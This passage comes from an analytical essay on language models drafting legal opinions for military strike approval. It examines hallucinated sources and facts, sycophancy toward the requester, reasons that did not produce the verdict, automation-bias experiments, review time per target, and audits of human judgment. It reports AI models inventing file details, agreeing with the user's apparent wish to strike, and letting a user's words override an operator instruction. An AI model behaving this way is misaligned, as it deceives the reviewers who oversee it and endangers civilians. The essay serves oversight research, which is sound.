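But the trial measured the quality of documents, not whether the judgment behind them was sound. Drafts A and B are both clear and well organised, so both might have scored well. The tools were exceptionally good at persuasive letters, in which the writer knows from the start which side to support. That skill helps a lawyer representing a client, but a strike opinion is supposed to tell the commander whether the attack is lawful, and a tool that can argue well for either answer gives an adviser little help in deciding that.

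The Minnesota trial suggests a further risk for experienced lawyers. In its last stage, the students had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The researchers advised lawyers not to use AI for legal tasks when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines, and an adviser in an operations centre at night is likely to be tired and under a tight deadline.

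### Invented facts and authorities

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that have no source. Lt. Col. Scott McMahan writes Army manuals at Fort Leavenworth with the help of CamoGPT and the models on GenAI.mil. He said in Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI* that the hallucination he and other doctrine writers see most often is an invented source, such as a 1994 *Military Review* article by a Colonel Jones that does not exist. He said checking is part of what he is paid to do.

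The newest models still have this fault. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available in November 2026, and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question, not the share of all its answers that are false. At a rate of 59 per cent, a model that could correctly answer 80 questions out of 100 would guess wrongly on about twelve of the other 20 and admit ignorance on eight.

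The rate also varies greatly between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, so the November model guesses somewhat more readily than the one it replaced. Maven's users have versions of ChatGPT, but which ones is not public.

The test uses general questions that a model must answer from memory. An adviser would normally give the model the target file, which should reduce guessing about anything the file covers. The risk is greatest when the template requires information that the file lacks. For example, if the template has a line for the source's reliability and the clinic file does not mention it, a model that tends to guess may write that the source has reported accurately in the past.

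In a strike opinion, an invented fact of this kind is more dangerous than an invented authority. An adviser can look up a paragraph of the Law of War Manual in a minute, and the legal rule in a proportionality opinion is rarely in doubt. The sentence about the source looks like a routine detail from the file, but it removes the main weakness in the case for striking at 14:00. To find out that it is false, the adviser would have to search the whole file and find nothing that supports it.

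### Agreement with the person who asks

An adviser could type "Draft an opinion supporting the 14:00 strike" or "Draft an opinion on whether the 14:00 strike is lawful". The first request will almost certainly produce something like Draft A. The model has then done what the adviser asked, but the adviser may later read the draft as if it answered the second request.

Language models can show what researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe even when the user has asked for an independent view. Training probably contributes, because developers use people's ratings to adjust models, and people tend to rate agreement highly. If a request mentions that the commander wants to strike before the trucks leave, the model could therefore draft an opinion that favours approval, even though no one told it to.

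While setting up their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that when a participant argued strongly against the side they had instructed GPT-3 to support, the model's suggestions followed the participant. To keep the model to its assigned opinion, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the participant's last sentence. This is old evidence from a model that mainly continued whatever text it received, and developers have since worked to reduce the tendency, but it shows that a user's words can override someone else's instruction. A legal office could put "assess the strike impartially" in its template and still get a draft that followed the adviser's leading question.

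No one has publicly measured sycophancy in strike opinions, or in the models now available through Maven, so its size there is unknown. The person requesting the opinion usually works for a commander who is considering the attack, so a model that leans towards its users' apparent wishes will probably lean towards approving strikes more often than rejecting them.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

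The reasons a model gives in a draft opinion may not be what led it to its conclusion. Suppose a draft approves the clinic strike "because the enemy will fire the rockets at a barracks tonight". The adviser deletes the barracks from the file, asks again and receives another approval, now "because the rockets would otherwise reach a reserve depot". The adviser deletes the depot too, and the model still approves the strike, giving as its reason that the rockets are dangerous. Something other than the stated reasons kept the answer at "lawful", perhaps the wording of the request or the examples in the template.

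When the template for a legal opinion ends with a fixed verdict, the model writes reasons to fit it, so the stated reasons are certain not to be what determined the verdict. A better model would only write better reasons for the same verdict.

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, a human judge would hardly have admitted in a written opinion that sympathy for the defendant had influenced the decision. Most participants in the writing experiments did not realise that the assistant had influenced them, so they would presumably have given their reasons in good faith. The same could happen to an adviser who edits Draft A for twenty minutes and then explains the decision to the commander in the draft's terms. The explanation would be sincere, and the commander could not tell from it whether the adviser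 had ever considered the case for refusing.

A stated reason can be sound even if it played no part in the model's conclusion. If the enemy really will fire at the barracks tonight, the adviser can check that, and it supports the strike however the model arrived at it. Checking the reasons helps the adviser judge that one opinion, but not decide when to trust the next draft, because reasons that had no effect on one conclusion reveal little about what the model will conclude when the facts change. No one has published a measurement of how often the reasons a model states in strike opinions differ from what actually caused its conclusions.

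### Military guidance and what a signature attests

American military guidance on these tools is mostly about protecting information and checking accuracy. DeLaCerda, a legal adviser at Air Force Global Strike Command, explains in *Large Language Models* that military lawyers have two duties of secrecy. As lawyers they must keep a client's information confidential, and as members of the armed forces they must process controlled unclassified information only on approved systems. Using a model may satisfy one duty but breach the other. For example, if prosecutors and defence lawyers in the same service shared a model that learned from its users' requests, one side's information could appear in answers to the other.

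DeLaCerda, writing in a personal capacity, thinks avoiding language models altogether may be the most prudent choice in many cases today. But lawyers have a duty of competence, which includes keeping up with technology, and DeLaCerda expects they will increasingly have to ask whether *not* using a model would breach that duty.

The services add general instructions to check the output. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) describes the tools as fallible and requires a "robust review process", which "may include" human critical thinking. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MARADMIN 018/26* (2026) requires Marines to verify a model's output before applying it to official products. In 2023, the Navy recommended against any operational use of commercial language models, according to DeLaCerda. The Marine message still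 lists that Navy guidance as higher policy, although the Pentagon has since put commercial models into Maven. It is unclear how a Navy or Marine lawyer with a Maven account should reconcile the two.

None of this guidance deals with the legal review of strikes or explains what a lawyer attests by signing a model-drafted opinion. By ordinary professional practice, a signature means that the lawyer adopts the opinion as his or her own advice and takes responsibility for it, whether or not the lawyer wrote every word. Whether it also means that the lawyer has read the target file, or has compared the harm with the advantage, depends on local custom, and the commander may assume more than the lawyer intends.

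A lawyer could fully verify the output, as the Marine Corps instructs, without judging whether the strike is proportionate. The lawyer could check every sentence of Draft A against the file, find each one true and sign it, and could do the same with Draft B. Verification would catch the invented sentence about the source's record, but it can't show whether six deaths are too many.

Outsiders seem to find a human reviewer reassuring even when the review is cursory. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a person, by an algorithm, or by a person who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People thought the algorithm alone was less fair than a human judge. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the reviewer barely looked at the recommendation, though it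 closed only part of the gap among Black liberal participants. If the public reacts to strikes in the same way, then even when a lawyer had exercised no judgment, a government would gain much of the credit for human judgment by pointing to the lawyer's signature.

### Signing a junior's draft

Colonels have long signed opinions that captains drafted, so signing a model's draft might seem no different. Experimental evidence gives the comparison some support. Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o applied the law strictly, much as a group of law students had when deciding the same appeal. Most people would agree that those students were not qualified to be judges. When a bright student drafts an opinion for a legal office, someone senior reads it, asks what it has left out and corrects it.

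Having a model draft the opinion is most like having a junior lawyer draft it when the senior lawyer has already formed a view and wants it written up. A colonel who gives a model half a page of notes on the clinic has done the same thinking as one who gives those notes to a captain, and either can tell whether the draft reflects it. The two are also roughly alike when the colonel reads the whole file before signing.

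It fails when the senior lawyer relies on the drafter to have found the problems. The captain told to write up an approval of the 14:00 strike may come back after an hour and say it can't be done, because nobody can explain why destroying rockets bound for a depot is worth six lives today. The colonel then learns of the difficulty from the captain. A model can also raise concerns, and a good one might mention the single source or the drone if its instructions ask for weaknesses. But it can complete Draft A without difficulty, so the colonel can infer much less from receiving a draft than if a captain had written it.

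Using a model can also increase the number of opinions the colonel has to read. A captain may write three or four in a day, while a model can write a hundred in a morning, so the colonel's reading becomes the slowest step in approving strikes. How people act in that position depends on how much they defer to machines and how much time they have left to disagree.

Drafting with a model may also affect the junior lawyers themselves over time. Colonels can spot a weak opinion partly because, as captains, they wrote weak ones and had to defend them. The Minnesota researchers warn that lawyers who delegate their reasoning, especially new ones, may lose or never develop the ability "to sit with a hard question". Their trial lasted only a few hours, so it could not test this, and no armed force has used drafting models long enough to know.

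## Deference to machine advice and the time left to disagree

A colonel who receives a hundred model-drafted opinions in a morning can't read every target file, and has to accept some of the drafts without checking them. That may be sensible if the drafts are nearly always right, or if the colonel tends to notice the ones that are wrong. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on legal advisers reviewing strikes, so the evidence on whether people notice such errors comes mostly from studies of cadets, doctors and law students.

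### Automation bias and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept machine advice without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of it. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an adviser approves a strike because a draft opinion wrongly describes the clinic beside the rocket shed as disused. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the adviser never asks whether a drone could follow the trucks because the draft does not mention it. The reported assumption at Central Command that Maven would flag stale intelligence, such as the entry on the school in Minab, was also an error of omission.

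Relying on a machine is justified, rather than a bias, when the reliance matches the tool's record and the person still catches a good share of its mistakes. How often people agree with a tool can't show whether their reliance is justified. If 98 of 100 drafts are correct, an adviser who approves all 100 unread will be right 98 per cent of the time but will miss both mistakes.

Researchers concentrate on cases where the person and the machine disagreed at first. They count how often people do the two things a good reviewer does: switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

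People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A finding from one job therefore may not hold in another.

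### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment with a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per round.

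In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the recommendation was correct.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds that allowed it, and more often when the task was harder. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

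Switching is not always a mistake, however. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. The curve shows who tends to change their mind, not necessarily who defers too much. For a legal office, it suggests some extra caution about people who have used a chatbot for a few months and feel they understand it.

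In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. Counting only the rounds that did, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in training, a distinction that made little difference to the public.

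This is the best evidence that future officers need not be especially gullible, and it counts against the assumption that military hierarchy makes people obey machines. The researchers think training may explain the result but can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI was more familiar, and 55 per cent of those invited did not complete it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about the same as the public. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust because, judging by the total number of rounds, it appears to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice.

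Identifying an aircraft is more like vetting a target than judging proportionality, because it has a right answer, which participants in the easier rounds could find by looking at a guide. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. If a draft omits the drone, the adviser has no wrong statement to reject, and the experiment did not measure how often people miss such omissions.

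### Doctors with a language model

Doctors, like legal advisers, are trained professionals who must answer for their decisions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 doctors in dermatology for *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it and gave a final answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

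When a doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and some of the doctors who gave way may have been less sure to begin with. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about page references, which legal offices might regard as the obvious protection against a model's mistakes. In the forty-page clinic file, a model could cite five real entries for the false statement that the clinic is disused, all based on the same old images, and an adviser who checked them would become more confident in that statement.

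Other medical experiments differ on the size of the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

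In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI support. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, while correct advice fixed a wrong one in 29. The 7 per cent is much lower than the mammogram figures, but it isn't directly comparable because it covers all assessments, including those where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make the experts give way to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

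Deference also seems to depend on how easily a person can check the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, that juniors agree with wrong advice more often, and that explanations from the AI do not consistently help. If this holds for lawyers, they would probably defer least on the number of rockets and most on whether six deaths are excessive, the judgment the law most clearly expects people to make.

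Some evidence also points against widespread copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared clinical notes by doctors who had a language model's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is reassuring about routine practice, but it might not reveal deference in the few cases where the model was wrong, because doctors and a good model usually agree.

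### Law students checking court files

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like the legal review of a strike. If a person who is sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 such cases, with files averaging about 55 pages. Some of the students had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on.

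Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on points that unaided students got right. The biggest improvements came on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut the time students needed by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

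This is fairly strong evidence that a language model can help a lawyer search a long file, for example to find when anyone last looked at the clinic. But none of the seven requirements in the experiment involved weighing one thing against another, and trained assistants mostly agreed on the right answers. The students also had ten minutes for each case, and nobody was waiting for their answer before launching an aircraft.

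Intelligence analysts write much of what goes into a target file, but there are more arguments than experiments about how far they defer to AI. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because they sound authoritative. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of strike scenarios that found trust in military AI varied with people's predispositions, the perceived stakes and the information on the screen. A single figure for automation bias is therefore unlikely to describe a headquarters accurately.

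### Lavender and the twenty-second check

The best-known reports of people approving machine output with almost no review concern Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The six said that Lavender rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group and had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that roughly one in ten people had been marked wrongly.

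The same officers said that, early in the war, the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm. Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, repeat the 20-second figure, which they say reportedly applied to some soldiers. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think that the checks probably did not last only seconds, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. No outsider has published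 records that would show which account is correct.

If the original account is right, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of full-time work. At an error rate of one in ten, the list would contain 3,700 wrong names, and a check on the target's sex would catch only the women among them.

Lavender was not a language model and, by these accounts, sorted people rather than writing legal opinions, so its use doesn't show how lawyers respond to a persuasive draft. The reports do show how a review can become nominal, with a person approving every target but nobody checking for the machine's most likely errors. In twenty seconds, a lawyer could read little more than the last sentence of a draft opinion before signing it.

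The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer raises a different problem. If commanders mainly chose a confidence level and a limit on civilian deaths, they made much of the proportionality judgment once, for thousands of future strikes. A general limit of 15 deaths can't take account of what a particular strike would achieve.

### Minutes per target in Iran

Michael Kurilla, who led US Central Command until 2025, said that it had built a system to strike "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that his successor was using it against Iran. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports the remark. The time for reviewing each target at that rate is easy to calculate:

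minutes per target = 60 × hours × reviewers ÷ targets

If five reviewers were on duty at all times over 24 hours, each of a thousand targets would get an average of 7.2 minutes of one reviewer's time. Staffing this would take about 15 people working eight-hour shifts. The number five is hypothetical, because the Pentagon has not published how many lawyers reviewed strikes on Iran.

The campaign slowed from its initial pace of a thousand targets a day. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* cites a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that American forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Shoker and Dorsey give a total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

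| Period | Targets per day | Minutes per target with five reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A day at Kurilla's rate | 1,000 | 7.2 |
| Average over Stanley's 96 hours | 500 | 14.4 |
| Average over the first 38 days | 342 | 21 |

The figure for a thousand targets is also misleading for the first day of the war, because the reviewers had started work before then. Planners had weeks to prepare, so lawyers had probably reviewed many of the opening targets long before the war began, although no public source gives the number. If they had already reviewed 800 of the thousand, five reviewers would have had 36 minutes for each of the other 200.

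But an early review can go out of date. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists reviewing previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals" as a precaution, as Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026). If each of the 800 older targets needed a three-minute check, the time left for each new one would fall from 36 minutes to 24. In three minutes, a reviewer might notice that an image was seven years old but would not have time to get a new one.

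An average also hides how much targets differ in the review time they need. An isolated radar in the desert may need two minutes, while the rocket shed beside the clinic may need an hour. A headquarters could have enough reviewers on average and still rush the few strikes that need the most thought.

Qualified people can spend a few minutes reviewing every case and still let serious errors through. At the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, staff attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen requirements. The court granted all 92 requests for judgment in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Reviewing strikes is different work with much higher stakes, and some military lawyers may do it more carefully.

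According to the Manual, the time available affects how commanders can apply the proportionality rule. Ezekannagha argues that the law requires fewer precautions when soldiers must fire back at enemy artillery before it moves, and more when there is time to plan. It would be strange if commanders could lower the standard for planned strikes by scheduling more of them than their staff could review. Shoker and Dorsey go further and argue that technology can raise the standard by making more precautions feasible.

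### How a more accurate model can let more errors through

Armed forces could try to solve the shortage of time by buying a more accurate model, which would usually help but could also make reviewers less careful. In this invented example, a headquarters replaces its drafting model with a better one and reviews a thousand opinions from each.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 50 (5 per cent) | 20 (2 per cent) |
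| Errors that reviewers catch | 40 (80 per cent) | 8 (40 per cent) |
| Errors that reach the commander | 10 (1.0 per cent) | 12 (1.2 per cent) |

The newer model makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but more mistakes reach the commander because the lawyers have become used to correct drafts and check them less. They would have to catch at least half of the newer model's mistakes to keep the number reaching the commander from rising. An armed force that tested only the models, without the lawyers' review, would conclude that the newer one was safer.

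The direction of this effect is plausible. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 research review, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The size of the fall, from 80 to 40 per cent, is invented, and nobody has measured it for strike opinions. If reviewers still caught 60 per cent of the newer model's mistakes, only eight would get through and the change would be an improvement.

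The number of errors also depends on how many strikes are reviewed. If the newer model let the headquarters review 2,000 strikes in the same period, 24 errors would reach the commander instead of ten, even if the lawyers were no more careless than in the table.

The errors that remain may also be the hardest to notice. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl points out that people are likely to miss a machine's mistake when it matches their own assumptions. Staff would notice a draft that put the shed in the wrong country, but if they already believed the clinic was disused, a draft that wrongly said so would not surprise them.

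### Loss of skill

Reviewers could also get worse at catching errors over the years. The Minnesota researchers warn about lawyers who delegate their reasoning. This warning applies to reading files as well as writing opinions, because a lawyer who rarely reads a whole file gets little practice at spotting weak intelligence.

There is some evidence of this outside the military. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes an MIT Media Lab study that found AI can make people worse at detecting fake news. The article compares this to how satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction. Judging whether a news story is true is somewhat like judging whether a report about a clinic is reliable, though military lawyers have training and colleagues that ordinary readers lack.

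In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced when the AI's advice was wrong. So a legal office whose lawyers never gained comparable experience would probably catch fewer of a model's mistakes. The cadets' results suggest that education can reduce undue deference, so this loss of skill is not inevitable.

### Early Maven in Somalia

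Supporters of military AI argue that better information leads to more precise strikes and fewer civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tested this against Airwars' records of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The Intercept published the same investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. At the time of its arrival in Somalia, Maven relied on computer vision and had no language model.

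Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

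These figures don't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities and loosened a rule that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and deaths without any AI. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role.

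The death toll is disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had by then acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, both from a strike in April 2018. A comparison based on the official count would include almost no deaths.

The analysis is more useful for answering the claim that AI had already made strikes safer. If early Maven greatly reduced civilian harm in Somalia, other changes must have outweighed the benefit. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its reply, as reported, included no figures.

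An incident in Syria shows how a correct detection can still lead to harm. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but someone still had to find out who was in it, and the detection left less time for that than if observers had been following the vehicle for an hour.

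### Deliberation or more strikes

Commanders tend to say that AI gives them better information faster. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. He favours using AI in target selection for that reason. Kurilla said that AI presents hundreds of thousands of data points more coherently. These are good arguments that AI can make decisions better informed. Some people infer that it must also leave more time for judgment, but neither man was quoted as saying that lawyers or commanders spent longer thinking about each strike.

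Shoker and Dorsey worry that even tools meant to protect civilians may mainly speed up targeting. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

The same software can lead to either outcome. Suppose, in another invented case, that the lawyers in a legal office work a combined 40 hours a day. Each review takes 40 minutes of reading and 20 minutes of weighing, so the office can review 40 strikes a day. A language model then cuts the reading to ten minutes without leaving out anything important.

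| What the headquarters does | Strikes reviewed per day | Minutes reading each file | Minutes weighing each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the model | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Keeps the same number of strikes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doubles the number | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Triples the number | 120 | 10 | 10 |

In the first case with the model, the lawyers have two and a half times as long to weigh each strike as they did without it. When the number of strikes triples, they have only half as long as they did without it. Commanders in all three cases could truthfully say that AI had saved the lawyers 30 minutes of reading per strike.

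To find out which of these happened, investigators would need the time spent on each review before and after reviewers began using the model, along with the number of strikes per reviewer. The recorded time may overstate the attention a strike received, because a file can stay open while the lawyer does something else. Investigators would learn more from how often reviewers asked the staff a question, requested a new image, changed the weapon or timing, or advised against the strike. If these became rarer as the number of strikes rose, the saved time was probably going into more strikes.

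Even that pattern could have an innocent explanation, since a better tool might help staffs propose fewer bad strikes. Comparing busy days with quiet ones would help. If the targets are similar but a lawyer questions one strike in five on a quiet day and one in fifty on a busy day, the lawyer is probably short of time. Giving the model to some headquarters several months before others would allow a better comparison. The Pentagon has published none of these figures for Iran, although Maven presumably records when users open a file and when they approve a strike.

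## What would show that the human judgment was genuine

Nobody can directly observe whether the adviser and the commander knew the material facts about the strike on the rocket shed, weighed them, felt free to refuse and had reasons of their own. Review times, questions to the staff and refusals are easy to count, but they are only indirect evidence of judgment. An auditor therefore has to look for behaviour that normally accompanies judgment and consider how easily people could produce it without judging anything.

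### Four things an auditor could look for

Software can record which parts of the target file an adviser opened. If the model's summary left out a report on page 31 that a clinic had reopened, and the adviser never opened that page, the adviser almost certainly did not know about it. Opening the page is weaker evidence of knowledge, because anyone can click through forty pages in a minute, and lawyers who know that the software counts pages will probably learn to. An auditor can learn more by comparing an adviser's records across several files. An adviser who opens every page of every file for two seconds is following a routine, while a careful one checks different things in different files, such as the date of the images in one and the assumptions behind the harm estimate in another.

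If the adviser recorded a view before seeing the model's draft, that is evidence that the adviser weighed the case, because the draft can't have influenced the view. Two sentences are enough, such as "Doubtful. The rockets are going to a depot, and nobody has said whether a drone could follow the trucks." But an adviser in a hurry can satisfy a rule requiring such notes by typing "appears lawful" every time, which takes a couple of seconds. The auditor could take ten of an adviser's notes, remove the target names and ask a colleague to match them to their files. If the colleague can't, the adviser probably wrote them out of habit.

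Refusals suggest that people are free to refuse, but a low number is hard to interpret. Suppose one proposed strike in fifty ought to be refused. An adviser who caught every one would still have about a 55 per cent chance of refusing none in a run of 30 strikes. Over 300 strikes, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. A long record without refusals is therefore suspicious, unless the staff drop bad proposals before the lawyer reads them or the lawyer gets them changed informally. Counting changes of weapon and timing would help to show whether such informal changes were happening. Setting a quota for refusals would ruin the measure, since an adviser could meet it by objecting to strikes that nobody much wanted. The auditor should also find out what happened to the people who refused. If one of them stopped being invited to planning meetings, other advisers will have noticed and may be less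 willing to refuse.

To test whether commanders have their own reasons, the auditor could take the opinion away and ask them why the rockets mattered enough to justify the strike. Commanders can rehearse an answer to that, so the auditor could also ask whether the strike would still have been lawful if the enemy had no launcher, or if a drone had already been overhead. Answers to changed facts are harder to rehearse. The method favours articulate officers over those who judge well but explain themselves badly. It also can't fully separate a reason the commander had at the time from one the commander sincerely put together later, so the interview should take place within a day or two. Ten-minute interviews about one strike in fifty would mean 20 interviews per thousand strikes, or a little over three hours in total.

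All of this together is harder to fake than any part of it, because a person who clicks through the pages without reading them will struggle when the facts change. Nobody appears to have published a trial of such an audit on military lawyers, so its error rate is unknown.

### Reading the draft second

Hiding the model's draft until the adviser has recorded a view gives the auditor evidence of the adviser's own view and lets the adviser think before the draft can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some answered before they saw an AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. Others received the suggestion at once, with an explanation.

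People accepted wrong advice less often with the designs that delayed or withheld the suggestion than with the explanations, but they still accepted some. These designs worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that helped most. That dislike matters because staff in an operations centre tend to find ways around software that slows them down.

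A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. An adviser who has already written "lawful" may likewise dismiss a model's output citing an annex that describes the rockets as obsolete.

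Answering first also does not prevent deference. The dermatology doctors all answered alone before they saw the language model's advice, and some still abandoned correct answers. Because their first answers were recorded, researchers could count these reversals. A legal office could likewise record each adviser's view before showing them the draft, then examine every case in which that view changed to match it.

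Reading the file and recording a view before seeing the draft takes the adviser much of the time that the draft was supposed to save. A headquarters could recover some of it by letting the model search the file before the adviser decides and write the draft only afterwards. The model could list every sign of civilians near the shed, with dates and page numbers, and the adviser could record a view from those pages. With a fleeting target, the recorded view might be a single sentence on the radio.

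### Links, opposing drafts and a blank verdict

Linking each sentence of a summary to the passage behind it lets a lawyer check a claim in seconds. In the experiment with law students and debt cases, an assistant that quoted its sources made the students faster and more accurate. But the doctors usually gave in to a wrong answer when at least one source seemed to support it. Links also don't show what the summary left out. Listing every entry in the file, including the ones the summary did not use, with a few words on each, would partly fix this. The report on page 31 would then appear in the list. The list might add two pages, though, and a tired reader might skip them.

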